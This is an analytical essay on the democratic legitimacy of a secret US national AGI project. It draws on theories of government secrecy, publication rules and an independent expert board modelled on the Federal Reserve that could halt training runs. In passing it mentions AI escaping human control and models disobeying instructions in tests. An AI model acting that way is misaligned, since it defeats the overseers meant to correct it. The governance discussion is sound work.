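Outside researchers might catch such mistakes, and Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. That estimate measures effort, and the increase in mistakes caught could be far smaller. A national project could also give some of these researchers clearances, but he expects officials to admit only a few because each could leak information.

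He used to think openness would do more harm than good, by starting a race that the most reckless developer would win. He now thinks developers are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not Americans do, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Even so, he would not publish the weights. As a compromise, he would let the public know what the latest systems can do and watch the people making the hard decisions, and let scientists study the models and criticise the developer's argument that they are safe. Once a model passed certain benchmarks, the company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining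 why it thinks it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise the document online without asking permission.

On the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader replied that all this would leak a great deal. Rivals would learn which research directions worked, and could use the results to raise money and the answers to train their own models. The reader thought American companies were probably worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the Manhattan Project, so the leaks might help those companies more than they helped China. Another reader answered that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, while the public and politicians can dismiss it as hype. That reader also thought monitoring could prevent most misuse by 10,000 researchers, with biology the main exception.

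The distillation campaigns that US agencies reported in September support the first reader's view in the case of a national AGI project. Giving thousands of people monitored access would create many possible routes for a foreign state to reach the model. The leaderboard and the safety case carry less of that risk, though a leaderboard still shows rivals what is possible. Officials could reasonably start by releasing the safety case, without the passages that explain how to build the system, and give a much smaller group access to the model.

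### Input, control and whether to build AGI at all

Under this compromise the same few people would still decide, as Kokotajlo admits, though they would hear from a much wider range of critics. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, think that is too little. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), they distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks the public for its views still decides which questions to ask, when to ask them and what to do with the answers. For example, it might ask people how a chatbot should discuss religion but never ask whether to train the next model.

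Lazar and Pascal believe the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. Most debate has assumed that goal and focused on guardrails. They point to human cloning, which societies have chosen not to pursue. The comparison is useful but limited, because a country that banned cloning did not have to fear that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage from it. A democracy could still decide to build AGI because of that fear, but the public would have weighed it along with other reasons.

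Their argument is aimed at companies, whose investors will ultimately set the agenda. They do not oppose government development, and would want a strong public alternative to private research if a democracy did choose AGI. But a classified project would have the same fault they find in companies. Officials would set the agenda out of public view, and national security would replace profit as the interest most likely to prevail over others.

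Lazar and Pascal also worry that if AGI is better than people at designing and enforcing rules, governments will be tempted to let it do so, and later to let it choose their priorities. They doubt that human supervisors would use the controls engineers gave them, since people who oversee automated systems tend to defer to the machine.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests another reason to deliberate before AGI arrives. It draws on the idea, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Society has been strong partly because rulers needed people. Industrial workers, for instance, could organise protests that were hard to suppress. AGI could do the work of officials and watch the population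 cheaply, so a government that had it would need much less cooperation.

Nuclear weapons have already made governments less dependent on public cooperation in war. Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), observes that a conventional war depends on large numbers of soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part. A nuclear war needs only a few people, and the rest have no way to withdraw their consent. If AGI also made governments less dependent on the public for policing and administration, a public that deliberated only afterwards might find that its disapproval no longer mattered much.

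Bullock and colleagues conclude that if AGI can be controlled, a very few people will end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in ways for others to share that control. They call this outcome incompatible with the institutions of a free society. They are equally concerned that if AGI spread to private groups faster than to governments, states might no longer be able to keep order, so they accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use the most advanced systems. Their view is consistent with guarding the model's weights, but hard to reconcile with hiding who gives the model its orders.

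### Speed, competence and elections

Thorough public deliberation is slow. Britain set up a committee on human embryo research in 1982, received its report in 1984 and passed a law in 1990. If Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI will improve, eight years would be far too long to deliberate about AGI.

But some decisions are less urgent than others, even with nuclear weapons. Van Buuren points out that only retaliation may have to happen within minutes, and India plans to take longer even for that. American planners estimated in 1985 that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is enough time to consult more people. The officials in Aschenbrenner's scenario might have only a week to decide about a training run, but the country could settle who makes such decisions long beforehand. The Commission proposed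 its Manhattan Project in November 2024, so the country has already had two years to discuss one.

A harder problem is that the companies will not stop while the public deliberates. Someone who insists on deliberation before a government project but lets private development continue has in effect chosen the companies to build AGI. Lazar and Pascal see this, and describe the present course as a choice people are making passively. To be consistent, they would have to ask the companies, and perhaps China, to wait too. That would take regulation or a treaty, a far bigger undertaking than a public debate about one federal programme.

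Dahl's distinction between technical and moral knowledge partly answers the doubt about voters' competence. Voters don't have to know how to train a model to have a view on whether one person should command it. But Dahl also stressed that the two kinds of judgement are closely connected. Whether it is right to use nuclear weapons first depends on how likely the war is to escalate, and whether it is right to race for AGI depends on how likely the AI is to escape control. People who know nothing about these risks will answer the moral questions badly.

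If the public must deliberate first, officials have to disclose something about capabilities and accidents as well as the rules, and experts who disagree have to argue in front of the public. Manin recommends organising such debates separately from election campaigns. They could also be held before small groups of citizens chosen by lot. Many voters would still ignore the debates, but that objection applies to every democratic decision, including the election of the officials who would run a secret project.

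Defenders of secrecy can say that those officials already have permission, because voters elect presidents knowing that they keep military secrets. Manin himself said in an interview (2008) that the chance to dismiss representatives at the end of their term is the most important democratic part of representative government. He did not think that everyone had to approve each decision in advance.

However, voters can't dismiss someone for a decision they don't know about. Van Buuren cites a finding that US nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, while a president can serve only two four-year terms. Voters also need to have been asked the question. The Commission published its proposal two weeks after the 2024 presidential election. The next presidential election is in November 2028, and Aschenbrenner expects a project to exist by then.

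Congressional funding would not settle whether the project is legitimate. As van Buuren says, legislators who vote to maintain nuclear weapons have not consented to any particular use of them. A vote in Congress to build AGI would likewise leave open whether the president could use it against another country or against Americans.

Elections would do much more to legitimize the project if Congress had openly debated it, and if its aims and a rule about who commands the AI had been published. Most deliberative democrats could then accept that some of the work had to remain secret, provided the public had also discussed which parts and why. Some political theorists defend this condition as second-order publicity, the requirement that governments decide in public what they will keep secret.

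## The case for secrets kept under publicly known rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed second-order publicity in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) in response to a dilemma. Citizens of a democracy are supposed to judge what their government does, but with some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). For example, if police asked a town whether to raid a particular house on Thursday, the occupants would hear about it and leave before the raid.

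Democratic arguments can support both disclosure and secrecy. Before Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. A public deciding about war needs accurate information about the enemy, but if the government had published what it was reading, Japan would have changed its codes, cutting off the information. Thompson thought citizens might well agree to secrets like this one if someone could ask them without revealing the secret.

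One way to reconcile secrecy with democracy is to defend the decision afterwards, as when the police raid a house without warning and justify the raid the next day. But by then voters can only punish a bad decision, not prevent it, and somebody in the government has usually chosen when they find out. Another way is to debate the general policy in advance. A town can discuss whether the police may make unannounced raids, and on what evidence, without anyone mentioning a particular house. This fails when the policy works only if nobody suspects it. Thompson accepted that some policies "require obscurity" for this reason, though he gave no examples. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) gives the example of a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, where any public hint would alert the target's guards.

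Neither solution settles who may decide that a matter needs secrecy. Thompson argued that officials may keep a policy secret only if someone has actually justified the secrecy in an open process. The policy's content can stay hidden, but the decision to hide it and the rules for doing so must be public. The American classification system partly meets this standard, because the presidential order behind it is published. By the same standard, the government could withhold the results of its classified review of frontier models but not the rules of the review.

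Congress would openly debate which kinds of information a national AGI project may hide, for how long, and who may add to the list. The project could then hide only those kinds.

### Kant's test

The idea that a policy should be able to survive publicity comes from Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this is a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish anything. A maxim that passes the test may still be wrong for other reasons.

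Kant's example is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour that lies between two parts of its territory. If the large state announced that principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the principle was unjust. But a state strong enough to ignore its neighbours could announce the principle safely, and so pass Kant's test. A surprise police raid on a gang would fail the test, because announcing it would warn the gang, although there is nothing unjust about the raid.

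The legal philosopher David Luban addresses both difficulties in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). The raid fails the publicity test only if its maxim is stated very specifically, because more general maxims are easier to publish. Police could not announce "We will raid this house on Thursday", but they could announce that they may raid houses without warning if a judge agrees.

That helps the defenders of an AGI project, perhaps too much, because a rule such as "The government may do in secret whatever national security requires" is general enough to publish and would permit almost anything. Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, and nobody has found a formula since. A workable minimum for an AGI project is that readers of the published rule can name things it forbids.

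Luban also suggested looking at why publicity would defeat a policy. It counts against a policy if people would resist it on good moral grounds, but not if, as with the raid, gang members would simply hide. A project that published its model weights would lose them to thieves, so hiding the weights is easy to defend. A secret instruction that made the model favour the president's party would also fail if it became public, but only because voters and courts would rightly stop it.

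Officials can apply Kant's test in private and decide that their own policies pass. Thompson's version requires an actual public debate. Luban gives a practical reason for such a debate, because officials who expect their policies to become public are more likely to adopt ones that could withstand publicity.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, and he thought some actions might be right only if nobody found out about them. He added that this opinion should stay fairly secret too, since ordinary people would misuse it. A government that followed him would hide both its secrets and its policy of keeping them.

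### Shallow and deep secrets

In *Legal Secrets* (1988), a book about contracts and other private dealings, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said. That is a shallow secret, and she can choose whether to ask about it. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret, and she can't ask about it however careful she is. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are unjust without a compelling reason. Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), because citizens can at least challenge a secret they know about.

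Pozen, a legal scholar, objected to comparing a government to one person hiding something from another. Some officials may know all about a programme while others have heard rumours and most of the public suspects nothing. He therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways.

One measure of a secret's depth is how many people know it exists, since each extra person makes a leak or a lucky guess more likely. Another is what sort of people they are. A dozen CIA officers with the same training will probably see an assassination plot the same way, but a few Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, may try to stop it. By the second measure, an AGI project known to 3,000 engineers in one agency could be a deeper secret than one known to 50 people drawn from Congress, the courts and several departments.

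Pozen also considers how much outsiders know: whether they realise that officials are hiding something, roughly what it is, and how they might find out more. The last factor is how soon they know. People have a chance to prevent the assassination only if they learn of the plot beforehand, so Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the news came out the day after.

Whether a secret is shallow or deep can depend on how we describe it. Americans knew during the Second World War that their government was developing weapons and hiding the details, so the Manhattan Project could be called a shallow secret. It could also be called a deep one, because few Americans could have expected an atomic bomb. A government that had announced only that it was "investing in AI for national security" could similarly claim that its hidden AGI project was a shallow secret. Under Pozen's approach that claim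 fails, because the announcement would not have given people meaningful notice of what was going on.

The distinction matters for legitimacy because people can consent to shallow secrets in advance. They can decide what kinds of information to give up, live without it for a while, and then judge the results. Pozen doubts that anyone can rationally consent to future actions they will know nothing about. He compares a public vote allowing deep secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote.

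Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of political authority. People are bound by many laws they dislike or have never read. They have authorised the government to decide within certain limits, rather than authorising the content of each decision. So, she argues, they can also authorise decisions whose content the government withholds. But on her account deep secrecy, where people don't know that a secret exists, has no such authority, because an instruction not to look for something cannot bind people who have never heard that there is anything to look for.

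This argument is stronger for operational details than for the rules of an AGI project. The limits on a government's power are part of what citizens authorise, so citizens need to know what those limits are. People outside the project can't tell what power they have handed over if they don't know whom the model obeys.

### Sorting an AGI project's secrets

The table applies second-order publicity to eight parts of an imagined AGI project, assuming that Congress has openly debated the rules.

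| Item | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open | Voters cannot authorise a project, or its secrecy, without knowing that there is one. |
| Budget | Total open, breakdown shallow | The total lets voters weigh the project against other spending. The breakdown could show rivals which chips and suppliers matter most. |
| Purpose | Open | Whether the project is for defence, science or military dominance is the main thing the public has to decide. |
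| Model weights | Shallow | Everyone knows that a model has weights, and publishing them would give the model away. |
| Training methods | Shallow; a single breakthrough may be deep for a time | People know that the project has methods of its own. News that a particular approach works could save a rival years. |
| Capability results | Shallow; a single result may be deep for a short, fixed time | The public should know which kinds of ability the project tests for. One result may show attackers where to look. |
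| Accident reports | Number and severity open, details shallow | Voters need to know whether the project is safe. Details may expose a weakness before engineers have fixed it, but people in danger need a warning. |
| Rules for use | Open, except for some exact test thresholds | Who commands the model, and what it must refuse, sets the limits of the government's power. A rival could exploit an exact threshold. |

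No row in the table is a deep secret as a whole, because the public rules would have to mention every kind of thing the project may hide. The deep secrets are single facts within a known category. Pozen's conditions for tolerating a deep secret fit these cases fairly well. He finds such a secret less objectionable when officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, would do severe damage by disclosing it, and afterwards admit what they did as fully and quickly as they can.

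Published rules are worth little if officials can suspend them in secret. Under George W. Bush, government lawyers privately concluded that neither the Convention Against Torture nor the American law against torture restrained the president in wartime. The administration also decided in secret that the NSA could monitor Americans in ways the surveillance statute prohibited. The published laws stayed the same, so a citizen who read them would have been misled about what the government thought it could do.

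One of the reforms in *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) is "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser has proposed that presidents publish a notice whenever they change or waive a published executive order. An AGI project could likewise announce that it had suspended a rule, even when it could not yet explain why. A rival would learn something from the announcement, but much less than from the reason.

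### Who can tell whether officials follow the rules?

Suppose Congress writes and publishes good rules for the project, including one that requires two officials to approve any change to the model's instructions. A voter who wants to know whether the project obeys this rule would have to see the record of changes, which is classified. The political scientist Rahul Sagar objects that a public unable to judge a secret policy is, for the same reason, unable to judge whether the policy fits the public rules.

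In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) argues that lawmakers and judges can't do this for the public either, because they lack the relevant information and the ability to work out how much harm a disclosure would cause. If the project's director tells a judge that releasing the record would help China, the judge is poorly placed to disagree. Elections may also fail to bring out the truth. According to the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), Sagar reasons that exposing the last government's abuses leads to demands for oversight, which would constrain the new government as well. He ends up relying on individual whistleblowers.

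The objection applies to shallow secrets as much as to deep ones. As the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out, a secret can conceal illegal conduct even when everyone knows the secret exists. People may know that the record of changes exists without knowing that it shows a crime.

Mokrosinska replies that governments can account for themselves without telling the public everything immediately. They can release documents later, as the Netherlands must do with its secret files after 25, 50 or 75 years, or show them to a committee. She accepts that late release leaves little chance to put things right, and that a committee depends on the secret-keepers for its information. Committee members from the governing party may also be reluctant to examine the government closely. Germany tries to counter this by rotating the chair of its intelligence oversight committee between the majority and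 the opposition.

Pozen has a more modest reply, which holds up better against Sagar's objection. Although a disclosure rule cannot guarantee disclosure, it makes concealment illegal and puts Congress and the courts in a stronger position if they find out. Rules also help people inside the project. An engineer who sees one official, acting alone, change the model's instructions will know that this is a violation rather than normal practice only if a rule forbids it.

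Some rules are much easier to check than others. For example, a law could end the project's authority every year unless Congress renewed it in an open vote, and anyone could see whether that vote took place. A ban on using the model to spy on Americans would be harder to check because outsiders could not see whether officials obeyed it. The project could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each classified rulebook, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. When the government eventually released the rulebook, historians could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the original, but not that anyone had followed it.

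Sagar is right that publishing the rules does not make a secret project accountable. But his objection applies to every arrangement that lets officials keep secrets, so it gives no reason to prefer one without public rules. It does mean that a claim to legitimacy based on second-order publicity is only as strong as the checks that accompany it.

### When the capability itself is the secret

Most public rules about secrecy concern things that everyone knows are possible. People can debate when the police may tap phones because they know phones can be tapped. An AGI project might discover an ability that nobody outside it knew was possible, and the ability's existence could be the most sensitive thing about it. A public debate about how the government may use that ability would then give the secret away.

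Lawmakers can often debate a rule publicly without exposing a secret if they do so before the discovery it covers. Suppose Congress passed a law today that required the project to warn the government's cybersecurity agency within a week of finding a way to break widely used encryption. The law would reveal nothing, since people have worried about such a discovery for decades. If Congress passed the same law a week after the discovery, foreign analysts would conclude that the project had found a way to break encryption. Filippo Valsorda's attempt to work out the recent cryptographic finding from the NSA's guidance shows how closely people read such signals. Supporters of an AGI project therefore have reason to settle its rules early and to revise them on a fixed timetable, so that a revision does not suggest that something has just happened.

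The rules can also refer to effects instead of methods, so that they cover many discoveries without revealing any of them. Legislators cannot list techniques that nobody has invented, but they can decide who must approve the use of anything that could disable another country's nuclear forces or let one person control the American government.

After the discovery, officials can refuse to confirm or deny that the model has a given ability. American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The refusal protects the secret only if officials also give it when there is nothing to hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as compatible with Kant's test if the public has discussed the grounds for them and procedures exist to check their use. A citizen who gets a Glomar response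 doesn't learn whether the model has the ability, but she knows that the government sometimes answers this way and why.

These methods work for abilities that somebody can imagine in advance, at least in outline. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Pozen thinks these were a deep secret rather than a shallow one, even though the public knew about the war and expected secret tactics. In his view, the technology was so new, and the decision to test it on people so shocking, that nobody had effective notice. He adds that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known it could lead to such devastating weapons. Similarly, people who approved an AGI project because they expected better missile defences and new medicines might have felt differently if they had known what it would produce.

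Officials who find something unforeseen will also be tempted to say that the existing rules were never meant for it. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska describes how this weakens any rule with an emergency exception, because each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet has made the same point about law, arguing that a government can always claim that the current emergency justifies setting aside the criteria for emergencies. Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, replies that self-preservation is democracy's most fundamental business. But his argument that the bomb was worth the harm to democracy doesn't show that anyone had agreed to accept that harm.

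Congress could at least prevent the project from assuming that anything the rules do not cover is allowed. It could require the project to tell people outside it about any important ability the rules do not cover, and to leave that ability unused until they decide what to do. It could also set a deadline for the government to tell the public that the ability exists. People could debate these rules without knowing what the ability will be. But if AI improves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, even a six-month delay could mean that the public learns of the ability after the most important decisions have been made. The public's protection during those months would then depend almost entirely on who received the report and whether they could block the ability's use.

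## The case for independent experts with a public mandate, on the central bank model

A board of independent experts could receive such reports and stop officials from using a dangerous ability. This might make the project more democratic, even though nobody would have elected the board's members and much of what they saw would be secret. Most democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates, which affect everyone with a job, a mortgage or savings. The usual defence of this is that elected politicians choose the goal in public and the experts only work out how to reach it.

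### Why governments tie their own hands

Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2 percent, and unions and employers agree on next year's wages on that basis. Once wages are fixed, the government can gain by breaking its promise. If it cuts interest rates, prices rise faster than wages, so employers find it profitable to hire more workers, and unemployment falls in time for the election. Workers who have seen this before will expect it and ask for bigger raises in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

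Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* gives the problem of time consistency as the standard argument for independent central banks. Central bankers who don't face an election have less to gain from a brief boom, so people are more likely to believe them when they promise low inflation.

The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. As Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress then gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. Today the Federal Reserve, or Fed, has seven governors who serve staggered 14-year terms. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but the president may remove them only "for cause".

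An AGI project has a similar problem. Its leaders can sincerely promise to stop training if a test looks bad, but with a rival close behind they would face the pressure Aschenbrenner described to carry on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Engineers and foreign governments would have more reason to believe a promise to stop if the decision belonged to people whose careers did not depend on winning the race.

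### A board that can stop the project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features* proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts, which Congress would create by law. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors working on site. They would vote at four points in a model's development: before its main training, after that training, before project staff start using it, and whenever someone wants to give it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case, and the project could continue with the model only if a supermajority of the board accepted it.

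Any worried engineer, or the president, could immediately halt a training run. If the project's staff could not agree on whether to resume, the board would decide.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an AGI board modeled on two nuclear agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members who make binding safety rules for civilian reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees weapons plants but can only make recommendations. The law that created it requires its members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. Her AGI board would combine that expertise with the Commission's binding powers. It would judge whether a model was safe to train or use, but would have no say in what the government did with it, or in whether to negotiate with China after a pause.

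### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote a 2018 book on when a democracy may delegate power in this way, and summarised his conditions in a lecture of the same name, *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023). Legislators should delegate only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians would struggle to keep their promises, and the experts would not have to make big choices about values or who gains and loses. After a public debate, legislators should set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. A review of the book in The American Interest, *Unelected Power* (2018), adds that legislators should plan how to monitor the agency and be required to object publicly if they think it is failing.

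The AGI board does best on the need for a credible promise and less well on the need for a clear goal. The British government sets the inflation target that the Bank of England has to meet, but Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Dahl thought no expertise could settle that kind of gamble. Congress could set the limit instead, much as American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a major core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Tucker would call the board's present mandate a "remediable" legitimacy problem, meaning that better legislation could fix it.

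It would be harder to show that public preferences are settled. Hardly anyone wants an AI to escape human control, but people disagree about how much risk to accept to stay ahead of China, and about whether to build AGI at all. A board can't resolve that disagreement for them. If Congress created one to avoid the argument, the board would have to take sides each time it voted.

A board that ran the whole project would fail the test about gains and losses. It would decide who could use AGI first, whether the military got it, and perhaps which industries AGI replaced. Tucker leaves taxes and social security to politicians because they involve choices like these. A board that judged only safety would come closer to passing, but Hastings-Woodhouse admits there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy. Members who worried about China might accept more risk without meaning to. Refusing to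 approve a model might give a rival the lead, and approving it would expose people all over the world to its dangers.

The hardest part is judging the board by its results. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but a board meant to prevent a catastrophe could go ten years without one through good judgement or luck. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has an established way to forecast AI catastrophes, and that engineers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. She proposes that a separate team estimate the risk before each vote. If that team also predicted more ordinary things, such as how often the next model would disobey instructions in tests, outsiders could at least check whether the board's advisers understood what the project was building.

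A president could also influence the board's verdicts through the choice of experts. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to see the risk differently from those who didn't. Tucker's remedy is a specific objective, which leaves politicians less room to change policy through appointments.

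### Independence without secrecy

An agency can be independent or secret without being both. The CIA keeps many secrets, but the president can dismiss its director at any time. The Fed used to be both independent and secretive, and its officials once had to defend the secrecy in court.

In March 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked for the records of two recent meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the Fed that steers interest rates. At the time, the committee waited about 90 days to publish its decisions. When it refused to release the records immediately, Merrill sued under the Freedom of Information Act. *Monetary Mystique* (Goodfriend 1986) uses the court papers to examine the Fed's first detailed written defence of secrecy. Goodfriend was a vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, so he was criticising his own institution.

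Fed officials argued that immediate publication would mainly help large speculators. They also feared that investors would misread the committee's instructions, that interest rates would swing more sharply, and that the committee would find it harder to change its mind. They said lenders would charge the government more to make up for the added risk. The Fed's staff estimated this could cost almost $300 million a year, or about 0.08 percent of publicly held debt.

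A district court ruled for Merrill in 1976. The judge wrote that if monetary policy needed secrecy, it was up to Congress to say so, which is close to Thompson's view that a democracy should decide in public what to keep secret. Two months later the committee stopped keeping the detailed minutes it had kept since 1936. In 1979 the Supreme Court sent the case back, allowing a slight delay if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests. The district judge then had to choose between the Fed's experts and Merrill's, who included Milton Friedman. In 1981 he ruled against Merrill, having decided that he lacked the expertise to overrule the Fed. The case fits Sagar's doubt that judges can assess officials' claims about harm, though it concerned interest rates rather than weapons.

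Goodfriend found the Fed's arguments weak. He argued that secrecy had not stopped speculation, because big investors paid specialists to guess the committee's decisions, and that publication would give everyone the same information cheaply. If markets might misread the committee's instructions, it could write them more clearly. He allowed that secrecy might be useful under some conditions, but thought that nobody had yet shown it to be good for society. The economist Lars Svensson, in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, judged that the Fed had lost the intellectual argument even though it won the legal case.

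The Fed still took years to change. In 1989 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that having to announce decisions immediately would take away a valuable policy instrument. In 1993 the Fed disclosed that its staff had kept transcripts of the meetings since 1976, when the detailed minutes had supposedly ended. The committee issued its first same-day statement in February 1994, and from 1999 it also explained decisions to leave rates alone. It now publishes minutes after three weeks and, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (2015) describes, transcripts after five years. The chairman has held press conferences since 2011.

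The Fed now announces its interest rate decisions on the same day, although its officials once said they could not safely do so for a month. This is a reason to be sceptical when officials predict harm from disclosure, but it isn't evidence that an AGI project could publish as much. Details of an AGI project could help a rival build its own, and interest rate decisions don't carry that risk.

Openness also had a drawback. *Transparency & Deliberation* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied the transcripts, and Calomiris (2019) summarises its finding that publication made committee members prepare better but also conform more. By Calomiris's figures, Fed governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 and only four in the next twenty years, though publication is probably not the only reason. Such conformity could be a serious problem on an AGI board, where the most useful member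 may be the only one who thinks a model is dangerous.

### A publication schedule for an AGI board

The Fed's timetable could be adapted as follows.

| Timing | The Fed publishes | An AGI board could publish |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Its goals and strategy, which it reaffirms each January | The risk limit set by Congress, the board's powers and its members' names |
| Same day | Its decision and brief reasons | How many requests it approved and refused, with the vote on each |
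| Three weeks | Minutes | The main arguments on each side, without technical details |
| Every six months | A report to Congress, with testimony from the chair | A report on accidents, risk forecasts and any breach of the board's orders |
| Five years | Full transcripts | Transcripts and safety cases, except for passages that would still help someone build or attack a model |

The law already provides a model for some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reports to Congress twice a year. The department must publish the reports within 60 days, leaving out material that could threaten national security.

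The same-day statement is the riskiest item, because China would learn from a refusal that the American project was in trouble. The board could meet on fixed dates, and Congress could let it hold back a refusal for up to three months. To protect dissenters, the board could publish the vote count immediately and the names later.

Waiting five years to publish transcripts suits a central bank because its next few decisions will be much like its last few. In an AGI project, though, the model the board approved might be obsolete within a year. Congress could require most transcripts to be published within a year and make the board justify each passage it wanted to withhold for longer.

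### Can the president fire the board?

The board would still not be independent if the president could dismiss members for voting the wrong way. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In August he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

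The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices struck down the FTC commissioners' protection and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind many independent agencies. They held that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf. But in Cook's case, five justices upheld the Fed governors' protection. They ruled that Trump had to give Cook notice of the evidence and a chance to respond before removing her.

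The justices treated the Fed differently because the early national banks had also been free of presidential control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is for now the only exception, and other agencies may need similar founding-era precedents. An AGI board has no obvious predecessor from that period. Congress probably couldn't avoid this problem by putting the board inside the Fed, because the Supreme Court declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

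Hastings-Woodhouse published her design nine months before these rulings. Her closest model for a board with binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president can now probably fire at will. Trump had already fired one of them in June 2025. Even the Fed is not entirely secure. Lower courts still have to decide whether the allegations against Cook justify removing her, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump would keep trying to do so.

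Congress could give the board less power to try to keep it independent. The justices left open whether the president must control bodies that only investigate and report, so members of such a board might keep their protection. But they could only warn Congress about a dangerous model, not stop anyone from training it.

Voting rules offer another safeguard. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum and supermajority votes. Suppose the law required four of five members to approve any large training run. A president who fired two sceptics would delay the project, because the three remaining members could not approve a run until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The rule would fail if the Senate quickly confirmed loyalists, or if the president claimed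 that Congress could not tie his hands on a military project and went ahead anyway. In that case the same-day statement would be valuable, because people would notice if the board stopped publishing votes.

### Whether central banks are legitimate themselves

Some critics reject the model because they don't think central banks are legitimate. When Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832, he said he would not make the rich richer at the expense of farmers, mechanics and labourers. More recent critics argue that central banks also favoured the rich after the 2008 financial crisis, when they bought huge quantities of bonds and so raised the value of assets that mostly belonged to the wealthy. If they are right, central banks themselves fail Tucker's test about gains and losses.

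In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker acknowledges that people can vote out their governments but not their "unelected governors", and that courts cannot make up for this. In his opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Roberts uses the same worry to argue for presidential control. He writes that voters don't know whom to blame when independent officials share power, and that officials who are free of the president often depend more on Congress.

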